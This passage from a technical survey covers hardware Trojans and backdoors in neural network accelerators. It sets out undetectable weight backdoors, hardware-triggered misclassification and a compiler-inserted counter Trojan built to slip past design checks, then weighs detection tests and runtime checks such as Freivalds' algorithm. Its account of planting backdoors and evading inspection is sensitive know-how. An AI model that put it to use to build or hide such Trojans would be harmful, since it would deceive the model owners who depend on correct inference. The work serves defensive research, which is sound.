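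The white-box version hides the backdoor in random numbers. It applies to a simple kind of network whose first layer has random weights and takes cosines of its weighted sums. The attacker draws these weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction. Adding the key to an input shifts every cosine by about half a period, and since

cos(θ + π) = −cos θ

every feature changes sign, and so does the final answer. Telling these weights from truly random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers assume to be hard. The rest of the training is completely honest, so even a proof that the company followed the prescribed procedure would not help unless it also covered the random numbers.

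Goldwasser and colleagues list four differences between such backdoors and natural adversarial examples:

- The backdoor can exist even if honest training would leave no adversarial examples.
- Using it requires the secret key.
- It survives a check that the training followed the rules, if the attacker controls the random numbers.
- The change to the input is much smaller, on the order of d^ε for a small ε instead of √d. For an image of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, that is about 2 instead of 28, ignoring constant factors.

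For the cosine network, the key distinguishes Trojans from altered inputs less than it seems to. The backdoor's owner activates it by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in this construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The planted weakness therefore gives the attacker no special power.

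Bogdanov and colleagues built a backdoor that does give its owner an advantage, though a different one. The owner can make a large change to the input that leaves the output almost the same. For example, if a neuron has the weights 3, 5, 2 and 4, adding (1, −1, −1, 1) to its four inputs changes the weighted sum by 3 − 5 − 2 + 4 = 0. Anyone can find this pattern by trying all 16 combinations of signs, but the search is infeasible with hundreds of inputs and many neurons. A trainer can avoid the search by choosing the pattern first and then drawing random-looking weights to fit it. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish these from ordinary random weights, provided the layer has far fewer outputs than inputs. The method requires a first layer of random weights that training never changes, which LeNet doesn't have.

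#### Extending the result to ordinary classifiers

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted a backdoor in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. On small colour photographs, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Eggen and colleagues object that the proof compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, not with the original itself. An owner who has the original weights would see immediately that the delivered weights differ, but not whether the difference is harmful.

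Eggen and colleagues come closest to removing the distinction between planted and natural weaknesses. Any network that separates two classes has an internal direction that leads from one to the other. They amplify this direction in a trained network's last layer, then calculate an image change that pushes along it. They conclude that such channels "need not be planted, only identified", but their experiments don't fully show this because the attack still alters weights. Finding the direction without changing the network would only give an attacker a normal adversarial example. They also only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable, while Goldwasser and colleagues prove that theirs is under stated assumptions.

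#### What this means for hardware

An undetectable backdoor, like any backdoor in the weights, leaves every node computing correctly. The owner can't reveal the tampering by comparing the weights with a reference, because honest training with different random numbers would also have produced different weights. For a Trojan in node 3, the owner can use f₃ as a reference. Anyone who repeats node 3's computation with the approved weights will see a mismatch whenever the payload changes the output, regardless of the cryptography in the trigger.

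The defences differ too. Goldwasser and colleagues show that averaging a model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input removes the effect of a backdoor, if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input. An attacker who can make a larger change unnoticed escapes this defence. Adding noise to the image also doesn't help if node 3 ignores what it receives.

### Honest hardware that disagrees

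f₃ can give slightly different results for the same input on different hardware, although the comparison with f₃ assumes a single correct result. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) ran the same simple matrix multiplication on two Nvidia processors. The exact answer was 1, but an A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905, because the two chips add numbers in a different order. A trained model is therefore a family of very similar functions, one for each kind of hardware.

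Möller and colleagues turned these differences into an attack. They first adjusted the weights until a chosen image lay almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. They then rearranged some weights or flipped a few bits until the model classified that image differently on two processors. With 32-bit numbers, this succeeded in at least about 94% of attempts for every pair of processors that didn't compute identical results, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The attack works only for images chosen in advance, and for no more than about four at once.

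Here neither the image nor the processors have been tampered with, yet one processor gives the wrong answer because the weights were changed. With the original weights, the image would have been far enough from the decision boundary that a difference of a millionth would not have mattered.

### The agreed function

Most of the contrasts in the first table have exceptions. A sticker on a road sign can stay there for years and needs no effort per image. The key to the cosine network also works on every input without being recalculated. A camera Trojan requires the same access as a hardware attack but has the same effect as an altered image. An attacker has less control over timing with a Trojan that uses a counter than with an input attack.

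The distinction that survives is whether each part of the system still computes the function its owner agreed to. For a node, this means the approved weights, the approved sequence of operations and a small allowance τ for rounding. Node 3 follows the agreement if

|x₃ − f₃(x₂)| ≤ τ

for each value in the feature map. For a link, the agreed function is simply to deliver the array unchanged.

| Case | Part that departs from the agreed function |
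|---|---|
| adversarial example | none |
| HAMLOCK | the chip, and the model if its weights were approved before the change |
| false feature map sent by an outsider | the link |
| Trojan in the camera | the camera |
| undetectable backdoor | none during use; possibly the training |
| hardware-triggered backdoor | none on the delivered weights; the weights differ from the original model |

This distinction separates input attacks from other attacks, but it doesn't separate a Trojan from other tampering inside a node. A node with a malicious circuit or malicious software breaks the inequality when it sends a false array. The owner would have to examine the device to tell which it has.

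The allowance also lets an attacker make many tiny changes in the harmful direction, which can add up. If the owner can enforce the inequality on node 3, and the last two layers are provably robust, giving the same answer for any change of up to τ per value in x₃, then a false x₃ either breaks the inequality or leaves the answer unchanged. The proof would have to cover only rounding-sized changes, which are far smaller than the 0.1 per pixel in the digit experiment, but it would have to describe the arithmetic that nodes 4 and 5 actually perform.

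## Why testing before deployment can miss a Trojan

A dormant Trojan leaves a node's outputs correct, so a test of the node's behaviour can expose it only if the test activates the trigger. Other tests examine the model, the design or the chip.

| Test | What the tester compares | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | the device's answers with the correct labels | triggers that stay off; a few extra errors among the ordinary ones |
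| Comparison with software | the device's outputs with those of a trusted program running the same model | triggers that stay off |
| Model scan | the weights, or the model's behaviour on trusted hardware, with those of normal models | anything in the circuit |
| Design inspection | the gates and wires with known Trojans, typical logic or a clean design | unfamiliar kinds of Trojan; later changes |
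| Power or timing measurement | the finished device with a clean one | effects smaller than the noise and the normal differences between chips |
| Microscope inspection | the finished chip with its layout | Trojans already in the layout; the configuration of an FPGA |

Comparing the circuit's outputs with the software's is a stricter test than measuring accuracy, where a few extra errors don't stand out. If both use integer arithmetic, their outputs should match exactly, so even one mismatch would need an explanation.

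LeNet still reads most digits correctly when FeSHI's payload zeroes a modest share of a feature map, so a tester who checks only the predicted digits would miss most of these activations. In a split network, the owner can also compare the feature map x₁ with its expected value f₁(x₀), which would catch them all.

### How many inputs a test needs

If each test input independently has probability p of setting off a trigger, the trigger stays dormant through m inputs with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. When p is small, testers need about 3/p inputs for a 95% chance of setting it off at least once.

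*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) describes a Trojan that compares each incoming byte with the one before and forces a reset when a specific pair arrives in order, such as 170 followed by 85. If a tester feeds in random bytes, each new byte has a 1/65,536 chance of completing that pair. A test with 10,000 bytes therefore has an 86% chance of missing the Trojan, and a test with 200,000 bytes has about a 5% chance.

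If the tester uses plain English text instead, every byte is below 128, so 170 never appears, p is zero, and no amount of text will trigger the Trojan. An attacker who knows the pattern can trigger it with only two bytes. Because p depends on the test inputs as much as on the Trojan, the formula gives no assurance against secret patterns.

Random inputs can also be a worse test than ordinary text. Amgain, Paria and colleagues simulated their language-model Trojan with 50,000 to 100,000 random inputs, and the payload never activated. They present this as evidence of stealth. But in their tests with real prompts, the payload activated on about 1% of the prompts that lacked the trigger word. If those prompts averaged 50 tokens, the rate would be about 0.02% per token, and the chance that 50,000 tokens of ordinary text would all fail to activate the payload would be only about 0.005%. The comparison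 is rough, because the simulation used a toy model and the prompts ran on much larger ones. Still, it suggests that ordinary text would test this Trojan far better than random numbers do.

The formula also fails for counters, because it assumes that inputs are independent. In the earlier example of a counter with a limit of 20,000 images, a test of 10,000 images will always miss the Trojan, and a test of 20,000 will always catch it, provided nobody resets the device during the test. With p = 1/20,000, the formula wrongly gives a 61% chance of missing the Trojan in the first test and a 37% chance in the second.

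### A Trojan added by the compiler

Ahmed and colleagues built FINN-Tro, their compiler attack of September 2026, around such a counter. They altered FINN, an open-source compiler that gives each layer of the network its own circuit on the FPGA. The attack works as follows:

1. The user supplies a trained model, and the altered compiler leaves its structure and weights unchanged.
2. When the compiler generates the circuit for the last computing layer, it adds a counter and a payload.
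3. On the device, this circuit calculates the logits correctly and collects them before passing them on.
4. The counter advances by one for each image. When it reaches its limit, N, the payload alters the logits, and the next circuit picks the highest of the altered values.

FINN can check a design by simulating it and comparing its output with a known correct one. But each check runs a single input and resets the circuit's state, so repeating the check never moves the Trojan's counter past the first image. Ahmed and colleagues set the counter's threshold, N, to 5, so the Trojan stays inactive during these checks. Scanning the model would not help either, because the Trojan is in the hardware.

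The experiments combined two triggers with three payloads to get six configurations. The periodic trigger acts on every fifth image, while the persistent trigger acts on the fifth image and every image after it. One payload adds 255 to the logit of class 3, another subtracts up to 255 from it, and the third swaps the logits of two classes.

They ran all six on an FPGA board with two networks that use one-bit weights. A small fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST) had a clean accuracy of 92.96%, and a convolutional network for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) had a clean accuracy of 84.19%.

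A periodic trigger leaves four images in five alone. If B is the clean accuracy and A the accuracy with the persistent trigger, the periodic accuracy should therefore be

0.8B + 0.2A

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the loss in percentage points in brackets.

| Network and payload | Persistent, measured | Periodic, predicted | Periodic, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, addition | 10.12 (82.84) | 76.39 | 76.20 (16.76) |
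| MNIST, swap | 74.74 (18.22) | 89.32 | 89.67 (3.29) |
| MNIST, subtraction | 84.33 (8.63) | 91.23 | 91.43 (1.53) |
| CIFAR-10, addition | 10.00 (74.19) | 69.35 | 69.80 (14.39) |
| CIFAR-10, swap | 68.97 (15.22) | 81.15 | 81.38 (2.81) |
| CIFAR-10, subtraction | 78.84 (5.35) | 83.12 | 83.29 (0.90) |

The predictions are all within half a percentage point of the measurements, so the counter evidently works as described. The persistent results also make sense. Addition makes the network always output "class 3", which is no more accurate than guessing. A swap mainly affects images of the two chosen classes, about a fifth of the total, and subtraction mainly makes the network misclassify images of class 3.

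The Trojan's hardware overhead was larger in the smaller network, MNIST. It increased lookup tables by up to 6.71% and flip-flops by up to 7.49% in the MNIST circuit, compared with 2.50% and 3.98% in the CIFAR-10 circuit. Neither circuit needed more than one extra memory block. The slowest infected versions processed 3.5% fewer MNIST images and 1.5% fewer CIFAR-10 images per second. Reported power stayed within 11 milliwatts of the clean designs, which used 1.6 and 2.1 watts, and most infected versions used slightly less. The Trojan's own consumption can't lower total power, so ordinary variation between designs must have hidden it.

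### Running the device for longer

When N is 5, a routine accuracy test on the finished board would expose most of these configurations. The smallest accuracy loss, 0.90 percentage points, might pass as normal variation, but it means that at least 90 in 10,000 answers changed, and comparing the board's answers with the software model's would reveal them. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could choose a larger N or a smaller constant.

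The owner can respond by testing the device at a much faster rate than it will run in use. At the speeds Ahmed and colleagues measured, the MNIST circuit could process a year of images from the earlier one-per-second camera in 43 seconds, and the CIFAR-10 circuit could do so in about four and a half hours. A tester who runs that many images without resetting the device will trigger any image counter set to fire within the first year, and can catch any wrong answers that result by comparing every answer with software.

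An attacker could make the counter's limit harder to reach in testing by counting clock cycles instead of images. If the limit were a year's worth of clock cycles, testers would have to run the device for about a year to reach it. Attackers can also make the trigger depend on both a counter and a sticker, as Amgain and colleagues propose for HAMLOCK. A long test with ordinary images could then reach the counter's limit, but it wouldn't activate the Trojan because the images wouldn't contain the sticker.

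### Searching the design for Trojans

A netlist, the full list of a circuit's gates and wires, includes a Trojan's gates even if they never activate. Inspectors could compare it with a clean netlist, but they often don't have one. Many researchers therefore train software to recognise Trojan gates from features such as their type and connections.

Bhunia, Kule and Rahaman (2026) report in *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* that their detector found 99.59% of Trojan gates and wrongly flagged only 0.02% of normal ones. They used Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known Trojans. They set aside only 15% of the data for testing, but their results count every gate in 21 circuits, so much of the score probably comes from training data. The rates for three circuits also contradict the counts next to them. For one circuit, they count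 all nine Trojan gates as found but give a detection rate of 78%.

Trust-Hub creates a further problem because it contains several versions of the same host circuit with different Trojans. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this inflates the scores by training the same detectors on 16 netlists from five host circuits and changing only which gates they held back for testing. The table shows the results for two common methods, random forests and XGBoost, averaged over the host circuits.

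| Training data included | Random forest: Trojan gates found | Random forest: normal gates flagged | XGBoost: Trojan gates found | XGBoost: normal gates flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| other gates from the same netlist | 85.4% | 0.06% | 93.7% | 0.11% |
| other versions of the host circuit, where available | 57.4% | 0.11% | 72.8% | 0.24% |
| no version of the host circuit | 39.1% | 0.31% | 54.9% | 0.74% |

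The bottom row is closest to the situation of someone who owns a new accelerator. Five host circuits are too few to predict performance on other designs, as Xiao and colleagues point out, but all five showed a drop.

A detector can miss half of a Trojan's gates and still reveal the Trojan. In a design of 10,000 gates with 50 belonging to a Trojan, XGBoost's rates would produce about 27 correct alarms and 74 false ones. An engineer who followed up all 101 would find the Trojan. But detection rates vary a lot. Across seven infected versions of one host circuit, a serial port, the random forest found only 7% of the 89 Trojan gates, or about six, so at least one version must have produced no correct alarms.

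*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) reports an even steeper decline. Its detector found 69% of Trojan gates in the main test but only 6% in unfamiliar circuits from a standard benchmark set, where 96% of its alarms were false. The study excludes sequential triggers, so it gives no detection rate for a counter like FINN-Tro's.

False alarms were a problem in a 2025 contest at ICCAD, a conference on chip-design software. Teams had to find ten known types of Trojan in netlists without a clean reference for comparison. According to Nader Tehrani and colleagues, the top five teams cleared only 70% of the 20 clean designs. The researchers' own method, a set of hand-written rules, cleared 19 of the 20 and identified 96% of the Trojan gates in the 40 infected designs. It checked all 60 in under a minute.

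However, they wrote those rules for the ten types in the contest. Several rules also assume that wires in the same group share a name, and an attacker who controls the design could rename them. The result shows that inspectors can reliably recognise Trojans whose structure they already know, but it gives little evidence about whether they would recognise a new one.

### Measuring power and photographing chips

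A dormant Trojan still draws some power. In *PATCH-FFT*, Senevirathne and Rezaei (2026) recorded an FPGA's power use during encryption and trained a classifier on the frequencies in those recordings. They tested eight Trojans that leak encryption keys. From a single recording, the classifier distinguished a dormant Trojan from a clean circuit with an average accuracy of 89.6%, where guessing would give about 50%. For active Trojans, the average was 92.3%.

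The results for dormant Trojans ranged from 77.3%, for one that slightly changes the chip's leakage current, to 100%, for one with a counter and code generator that run continuously. FINN-Tro's counter would probably be harder to detect this way because it advances only once per image, or about every 50,000 clock cycles in the CIFAR-10 circuit. However, the added circuitry also handles the logits of every image, which might make the Trojan easier to detect.

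If errors were independent, a tester with a 10% error rate per recording could take a majority vote over 15 recordings and be right more than 99.9% of the time. But errors caused by differences between chips would not average out, and all of Senevirathne and Rezaei's recordings for a given Trojan came from one FPGA. When they simulated such differences, accuracy for dormant Trojans fell to 80.4% at the highest setting. They also trained a separate classifier for each Trojan, using examples of that Trojan and the clean circuit, but an owner who suspects an unknown Trojan has no examples of it to train on.

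Microscope inspection can find a Trojan without activating it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Kison and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of four chips with their layouts to find deliberately changed cells. They found every change in the three chips with larger features (90, 65 and 40 nanometres), but missed some in the 28-nanometre chip. Electronics For You reported about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

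Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the same images in 2026 with a method that compares the positions of vias, the tiny vertical connections in a chip. They found every change in all four chips and had fewer false alarms on three of them. False alarms did not fall on the 65-nanometre chip, because the method counted bright spots in the images as vias.

But in the original experiment, the changed cells often looked different from the ones they replaced. Dorschel and colleagues used the look-alike cells described earlier to design a backdoor in the open-source processor Ibex. The backdoor gives a program privileges it shouldn't have, and the change would be invisible in images of this quality. The researchers recommend that designers avoid cells that look like others with a different function, and expect this to have little effect on the chip's size or speed.

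Even a perfect match between chip and layout would not rule out FINN-Tro, because the Trojan is in the bitstream and an infected FPGA has the same silicon as a clean one.

### How strong is the case for "undetectable"?

Several papers make claims about stealth that they didn't fully test. Amgain and colleagues call HAMLOCK's circuits "practically impossible to detect", but they ran no hardware tests. They argue that testers can't cover a neural network's range of inputs, that useful power measurements often need special sensors on the chip, and that the Trojan's effect is smaller than the normal variation between chips. These arguments are plausible for LeNet, where the circuits barely change power use, but weaker for VGG-16, where the increase reaches 3.4%. Whether a tester could detect that increase depends on how much power use varies between clean copies of the accelerator, which the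 paper doesn't measure.

Amgain, Paria and colleagues also left out physical measurements for the language-model version. They say their Trojan evades GNN4TJ, a tool that scans circuit designs, but they support this with an argument about the circuit's structure and give no detection rate.

A tool that looks for rarely active wires might well flag one in the Trojan, perhaps among many harmless ones. The researchers argue that such tools would find nothing, because each of the Trojan's comparisons is true about half the time. That is correct for the separate comparisons, but the wire that combines them and switches on the payload is active only when all of them are true. In the researchers' simulation, the payload never activated in at least 50,000 inputs, so this wire, or a later one that also checks whether the model is generating text, must have stayed off throughout.

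The claim that FINN-Tro is stealthy holds for the compiler's own check. Ahmed and colleagues also say that infected designs are hard to distinguish by their size and power use. Their power figures support this, but the infected MNIST circuits have 850 to 922 more lookup tables than the clean circuit's 13,743, a difference that anyone with both designs would notice.

A clean design is easy to get in this case because FINN is open source. A suspicious user could compile the same model with a trusted copy and compare the results. The user could also compare the code that the two copies generate for the last layer, where the counter would appear as extra lines. An owner who buys a finished accelerator, as with SoWaF and FeSHI, usually can't do this.

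## Checking a node's output during inference

When a Trojan's payload acts, node 3's output no longer matches f₃(x₂), so a check during inference can detect the Trojan even if its trigger is unknown. A test before deployment has to set off the trigger itself, whereas a check during inference only has to be running when something else sets it off.

The owner could check node 3's output by repeating its work on a trusted device, but that device could have run layer 3 in the first place. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that take less work than running the layer, or that need less trust.

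### Recomputing a few filters

SHEATH, the 2024 defence for horizontal collaboration, has a trusted node repeat a small part of its neighbour's layer. A filter is the set of kernels that produces one output channel. The method has four steps:

1. The trusted node receives the untrusted node's output and also a copy of its input.
2. It computes a few of the layer's filters itself.
3. It compares the resulting channels with the same channels in the untrusted node's output.
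4. If they match, it uses the feature map as it is. If they differ, a small network predicts all the other channels from the recomputed ones, and the prediction replaces the suspicious map.

Asif and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers, including EdgeCNN, which they designed. The table shows the percentage of feature maps that the check correctly labelled as noisy or clean.

| Network | 1 filter | 3 filters | Filters needed for 100% |
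|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 98.62 | 100 | 3 |
| EdgeCNN | 95.13 | 99.87 | 10 |
| MiniVGGNet | 89.83 | 99.89 | 7 |

The last 99.89% is uncertain, because the paper attributes it to three filters in one place and five in another.

These percentages overstate the detector's performance because they include the clean maps, which it never flagged by mistake. It missed 42 noisy maps in LeNet, 150 in EdgeCNN and 370 in MiniVGGNet. The paper also gives an AUC of 0.925 for EdgeCNN. With no false alarms, that means the detector caught 85% of the noisy maps and missed about one attack in seven, apparently with one filter.

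A few filters were enough because the attacks scattered their changes over the whole feature map. Suppose a channel has 100 values and the attacker alters 5% of all values at random. The chance that this channel has no altered values is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If the attacker alters only 1%, the chance is 37%. EdgeCNN's measured detection accuracy likewise rose from 96.60% to 99.98% as the share of altered values went from 1% to 5%. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.52% and 99.48%, when the attack flipped signs instead of adding noise. This may be because ReLU produces many zeros, and flipping the sign of a zero doesn't change it.

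In the recovery step, the trusted node computed five of the 64 filters in EdgeCNN's attacked layer and predicted the other 59. Under strong noise, this raised the network's accuracy from 12.51% to 97.55%, compared with 98.87% without an attack. Accuracy after recovery was the same at every noise level, presumably because the prediction doesn't use the untrusted node's output. If so, recovery should work just as well on a replayed feature map, which StAIn's noise filters can't repair.

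Detection with SHEATH took 0.203 seconds, modestly less than the 0.278 seconds needed to repeat the whole layer, and recovery after an alarm took another 0.463 seconds. SHEATH is therefore faster on average only if fewer than about 16% of images raise an alarm. Repeating the layer also gives the exact feature map, so it needs no recovery step. Asif and colleagues measured these times on a laptop and a cloud graphics card, and the results may differ on a Raspberry Pi.

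### Two bad nodes in a row, and a threshold of zero

SHEATH needs a correct copy of the untrusted node's input. In the five-node LeNet, nodes 2, 3 and 4 are all untrusted, so the owner cannot rely on node 3 to check node 2. If both are malicious, node 2 can send a false x₂, and node 3 can skip the check and compute its own layer correctly. Even an honest node 4 would recompute f₃ from the false x₂ and get the same result node 3 sent. Asif and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest not giving consecutive layers to untrusted nodes. With five nodes, the owner would then have to trust node 3 as well as nodes 1 and 5.

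The owner could instead have every node send a copy of its output to node 5, which would check

x₂ = f₂(x₁), x₃ = f₃(x₂), x₄ = f₄(x₃)

Node 1 is trusted, so x₁ is correct. If all three equations hold in full, x₄ is correct too, even if all three middle nodes are working together. This method adds traffic and gives node 5 more work, so it is even more important that the checks require little computation.

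The alarm threshold is the other weak assumption. SHEATH averages the squared differences between the channels and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. A threshold of zero worked in the experiments because the same system computed both sides of the comparison. Two different devices may round differently, so an honest node could set off the alarm on almost every image.

Raising the threshold makes attacks easier to hide, because averaging masks a large change to a single value. In a channel of 576 values, a threshold of 0.0001 would let an attacker change one value by 0.24, while rounding errors on an honest node might be around a millionth. Limiting each difference, as the allowance τ does in the agreed function, avoids this.

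### Choosing the filters at random

An attacker who learns which five filters the trusted node recomputes can leave those alone and alter the other 59. The trusted node should therefore choose new filters at random for each image. If the attacker alters a of 64 filters and the node checks five, the chance of catching the change is

1 − C(64 − a, 5) / C(64, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five filters from n.

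| Altered filters | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% |
| 4 | 28.4% |
| 8 | 49.9% |
| 16 | 77.5% |
| 32 | 97.4% |

To catch a single altered filter 95% of the time, the node would have to check 61 of the 64, which saves almost nothing over checking them all. A Trojan that fires often would still be caught, since the chance of detecting it at least once reaches 95% after 37 firings. A Trojan that fires only once, on the night of a burglary, would probably go undetected.

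Altering only one filter limits the damage an attacker can do. FeSHI had to zero 29% of LeNet's first feature map to reduce the network's accuracy by 10%, and one filter out of 64 produces only 1.6% of a layer's output. The attacker could write very large values into that one channel, but a simple range check would catch them. Carefully chosen values within the normal range could still do damage, but designing them requires knowledge of the later layers.

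Random checks also require the node to send its output before it learns which filters will be checked. Otherwise, it can compute those filters correctly and falsify the rest. *VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a commitment, a short code calculated from data that fixes the data without revealing it. In this system, a small device such as a camera hands its neural network to a more powerful neighbour, such as a games console. The neighbour returns the answer and a commitment to its intermediate results. The camera later picks some of these results, recomputes them and compares the values.

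This cut the delay by 28% to 83% compared with running the network on the camera, depending on the security settings. The delay is shorter partly because the camera can check results later, when it is idle. However, it may then detect a false "nobody in the warehouse" result only after a burglary is over.

### Duplicating the layer and taking a vote

Two nodes that both compute layer 3 can expose each other's errors, and three can outvote a bad one. If each node has an independent 2% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least two of three are is

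3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.12%

The vote has to take place on a trusted node. The group also needs memory for two extra copies of the layer, which is a heavy burden when the network was split because its devices were short of memory.

The calculation fails if the three nodes contain the same chip. A Trojan that the supplier built into all of them can make all three send the same wrong x₃, and the vote is then unanimous. The chance of a wrong result goes back to 2%. Whether the copies really fire together depends on the trigger:

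- A rare internal value or a sticker in the image will set off every copy, because all of them receive the same x₂. FeSHI's changing band doesn't alter this, as the circuit picks the band from the layer's input.
- Counters fire together only if they are in step. The owner can restart the devices at different times, so that one copy fires before the others and disagrees with them.
- An outside signal may reach only one device, but three devices in the same room might all receive it.

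Identical chips can share a Trojan and agree on a wrong output. Using chips from different suppliers removes the shared Trojan, but differences in rounding can then make correct outputs disagree. Integer arithmetic avoids this problem because integer sums are the same in any order, as long as no result is too large for the format. The owner can therefore buy different chips and still require an exact match.

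Duplicating only some of the images takes less work. Suppose the owner repeats a random 10% of them, and the node can't tell which. The Trojan from the earlier example, which fires 32 times a year, has a 97% chance of being caught within the year. The burglary Trojan has a 10% chance.

In refereed schemes, when two providers disagree, they compare their intermediate results, and the referee, here the trusted device, recomputes only the first step where they differ. In the running example, that step is one layer. According to a review by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, such schemes need only one honest provider among several. If all the providers use identical infected chips, there may be no honest provider.

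### Freivalds' check

Sampling five filters misses an error in a sixth. Freivalds' algorithm avoids this by mixing all the filters into one. Before ReLU, a convolution is a matrix product

Y = WX

in which each row of W is a filter, each column of X is a patch of the input, and each row of Y is an output channel. Once the node has sent Y, the checker proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random number for each row and collect them in a vector r.
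2. Multiply each row of W by its random number and add up the rows. The result, rᵀW, is a single mixed filter.
3. Apply this filter to the input, which gives rᵀWX.
4. Mix the rows of the node's Y with the same random numbers, which gives rᵀY, and compare.

For example, let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and X the rows (1, 2) and (4, 0). The correct Y has the rows (6, 4) and (13, 2). With r = (3, 5), the mixed filter is 3 × (2, 1) + 5 × (1, 3) = (11, 18). Applying this filter to X gives 11 × (1, 2) + 18 × (4, 0) = (83, 22).

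| Rows of Y that the node sends | Mixed with r | Equal to (83, 22)? |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 4) and (13, 2), correct | (83, 22) | yes |
| (6, 4) and (12, 2), false | (78, 22) | no |
| (11, 4) and (10, 2), false | (83, 22) | yes, by bad luck |
| (6.01, 4) and (12.99, 2), honest rounding | (82.98, 22) | no |

The third answer passes because its errors, +5 and −3, cancel when multiplied by 3 and 5. A node that doesn't know r can produce such errors only by chance. If each random number is one of S equally likely values, a false Y passes with a probability of at most 1/S, because whatever the other numbers are, at most one value of the number for a faulty row can cancel the error. With 31-bit numbers, this limit is about one in two billion, whether the node altered one filter or all of them.

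#### How much work it saves

For a matrix W with m rows and n columns and an X with B columns, computing the product takes mnB multiplications, and checking it takes

mn + nB + mB

LeNet's first layer has 6 filters with 25 weights each and applies them at 576 positions. Computing the layer's output takes 86,400 multiplications, and checking it takes 18,006, about a fifth as many. The check saves nothing for a fully connected layer that processes one image (B = 1), because calculating rᵀW takes as many multiplications as calculating the output.

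*Slalom* (2018) avoids this by calculating rᵀW once in advance and keeping r secret. In the usual LeNet, layer 4 turns 120 numbers into 84. Node 5 could store the 84 numbers in r and the 120 in rᵀW, and check each answer with 204 multiplications instead of 10,080. It wouldn't need to store layer 4's weights.

Reusing the same secret vector r makes an undetected error more likely, but only in proportion to the number of checks. Over a year of checking one image per second, the upper limit on the probability of an undetected error rises from one in two billion to about 1.5%. Adding a second secret vector lowers that limit to less than one in a hundred billion.

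In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) describe a check that needs no secret. They first considered an r that is mostly zeros, which makes rᵀW quick to calculate but almost always misses a single wrong value, for the same reason that five random filters miss a sixth. They therefore pass the outputs through an error-correcting code, which turns one wrong value into many, so a sparse check of the encoded outputs is likely to hit at least one. Anyone can prepare the encoded weights in advance because the model is public.

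#### Rounding

Freivalds' check can reject an honest node when the computation uses ordinary floating-point numbers. In the last row of the example, the honest node was off by only 0.01 in two places, but the mixed results no longer matched. A tolerance would help, but it has to cover the combined rounding errors of all the rows, so an attacker could make a larger change to one row without being detected.

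Merbaum and colleagues therefore convert the weights and inputs of each product to integers and compute modulo a 31-bit prime. For the models they tested, the conversion changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%. Modular arithmetic treats y and y plus the prime as the same number, so the system has to ensure that no correct result is large enough to wrap around, and the checker must reject values outside the allowed range.

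The check is also limited to multiplication and addition, so the node has to send its sums before ReLU, and the checker applies ReLU and any other non-linear steps itself. Integer networks need rounding between layers to keep their numbers small, and *Range-Arithmetic* (2025) extends verification to a matrix product followed by this rounding.

In Merbaum and colleagues' system, a server runs a whole language model and streams the results of its matrix products to a laptop, which checks them and does the non-linear steps. A laptop without a separate graphics card produced 7 to 15 checked tokens per second with Llama 4, a 400-billion-weight model that it couldn't have run itself. But the two machines had a fast, one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the laptop had 30 gigabytes of memory, far more than a microcontroller or a Raspberry Pi 3.

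Freivalds' check looks like the best fit for a small network like the five-node example. It needs a trusted checker, but almost any processor can do the 204 multiplications, including a simple one from a different supplier. Nobody appears to have tested the check against a hardware Trojan in a horizontally split network.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated part of a processor. Other software on the device, including the operating system, can't read or change what runs there. The processor can use a key from the manufacturer to sign a statement about which code it has loaded. A model owner who receives such a statement from node 3 knows that the approved program is running. This would stop a device owner from swapping the weights through ordinary software, as in the experiments of Mohammed and colleagues.

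An enclave's signed statement describes the code, but a hardware Trojan is in the circuit that runs it. A processor with a Trojan can load the right program, sign an accurate statement and then multiply incorrectly. Enclaves are fast, but Xia and colleagues note that the user has to trust the hardware vendor and the enclave's implementation. The vendor is a possible attacker here.

Companies currently promote enclaves mainly for keeping data private. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that let a server read a user's encrypted data only if it can prove it is trustworthy. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's documentation for its H100 processor excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection. This exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but in horizontal collaboration the suspect may have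 the device at home.

Speed and price are also obstacles. Zhang, Wang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that neural networks run slowly in a processor's enclave, and that enclaves for accelerators were starting to appear in data-centre graphics cards, which cost over $10,000. A small enclave can still be useful if it only does the checking. In *Slalom*, the enclave sends the large matrix products to a faster, untrusted processor and verifies the results with Freivalds' check. The same arrangement inside node 3 would catch a Trojan in its accelerator if the main processor is clean.

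### Cryptographic proofs of inference

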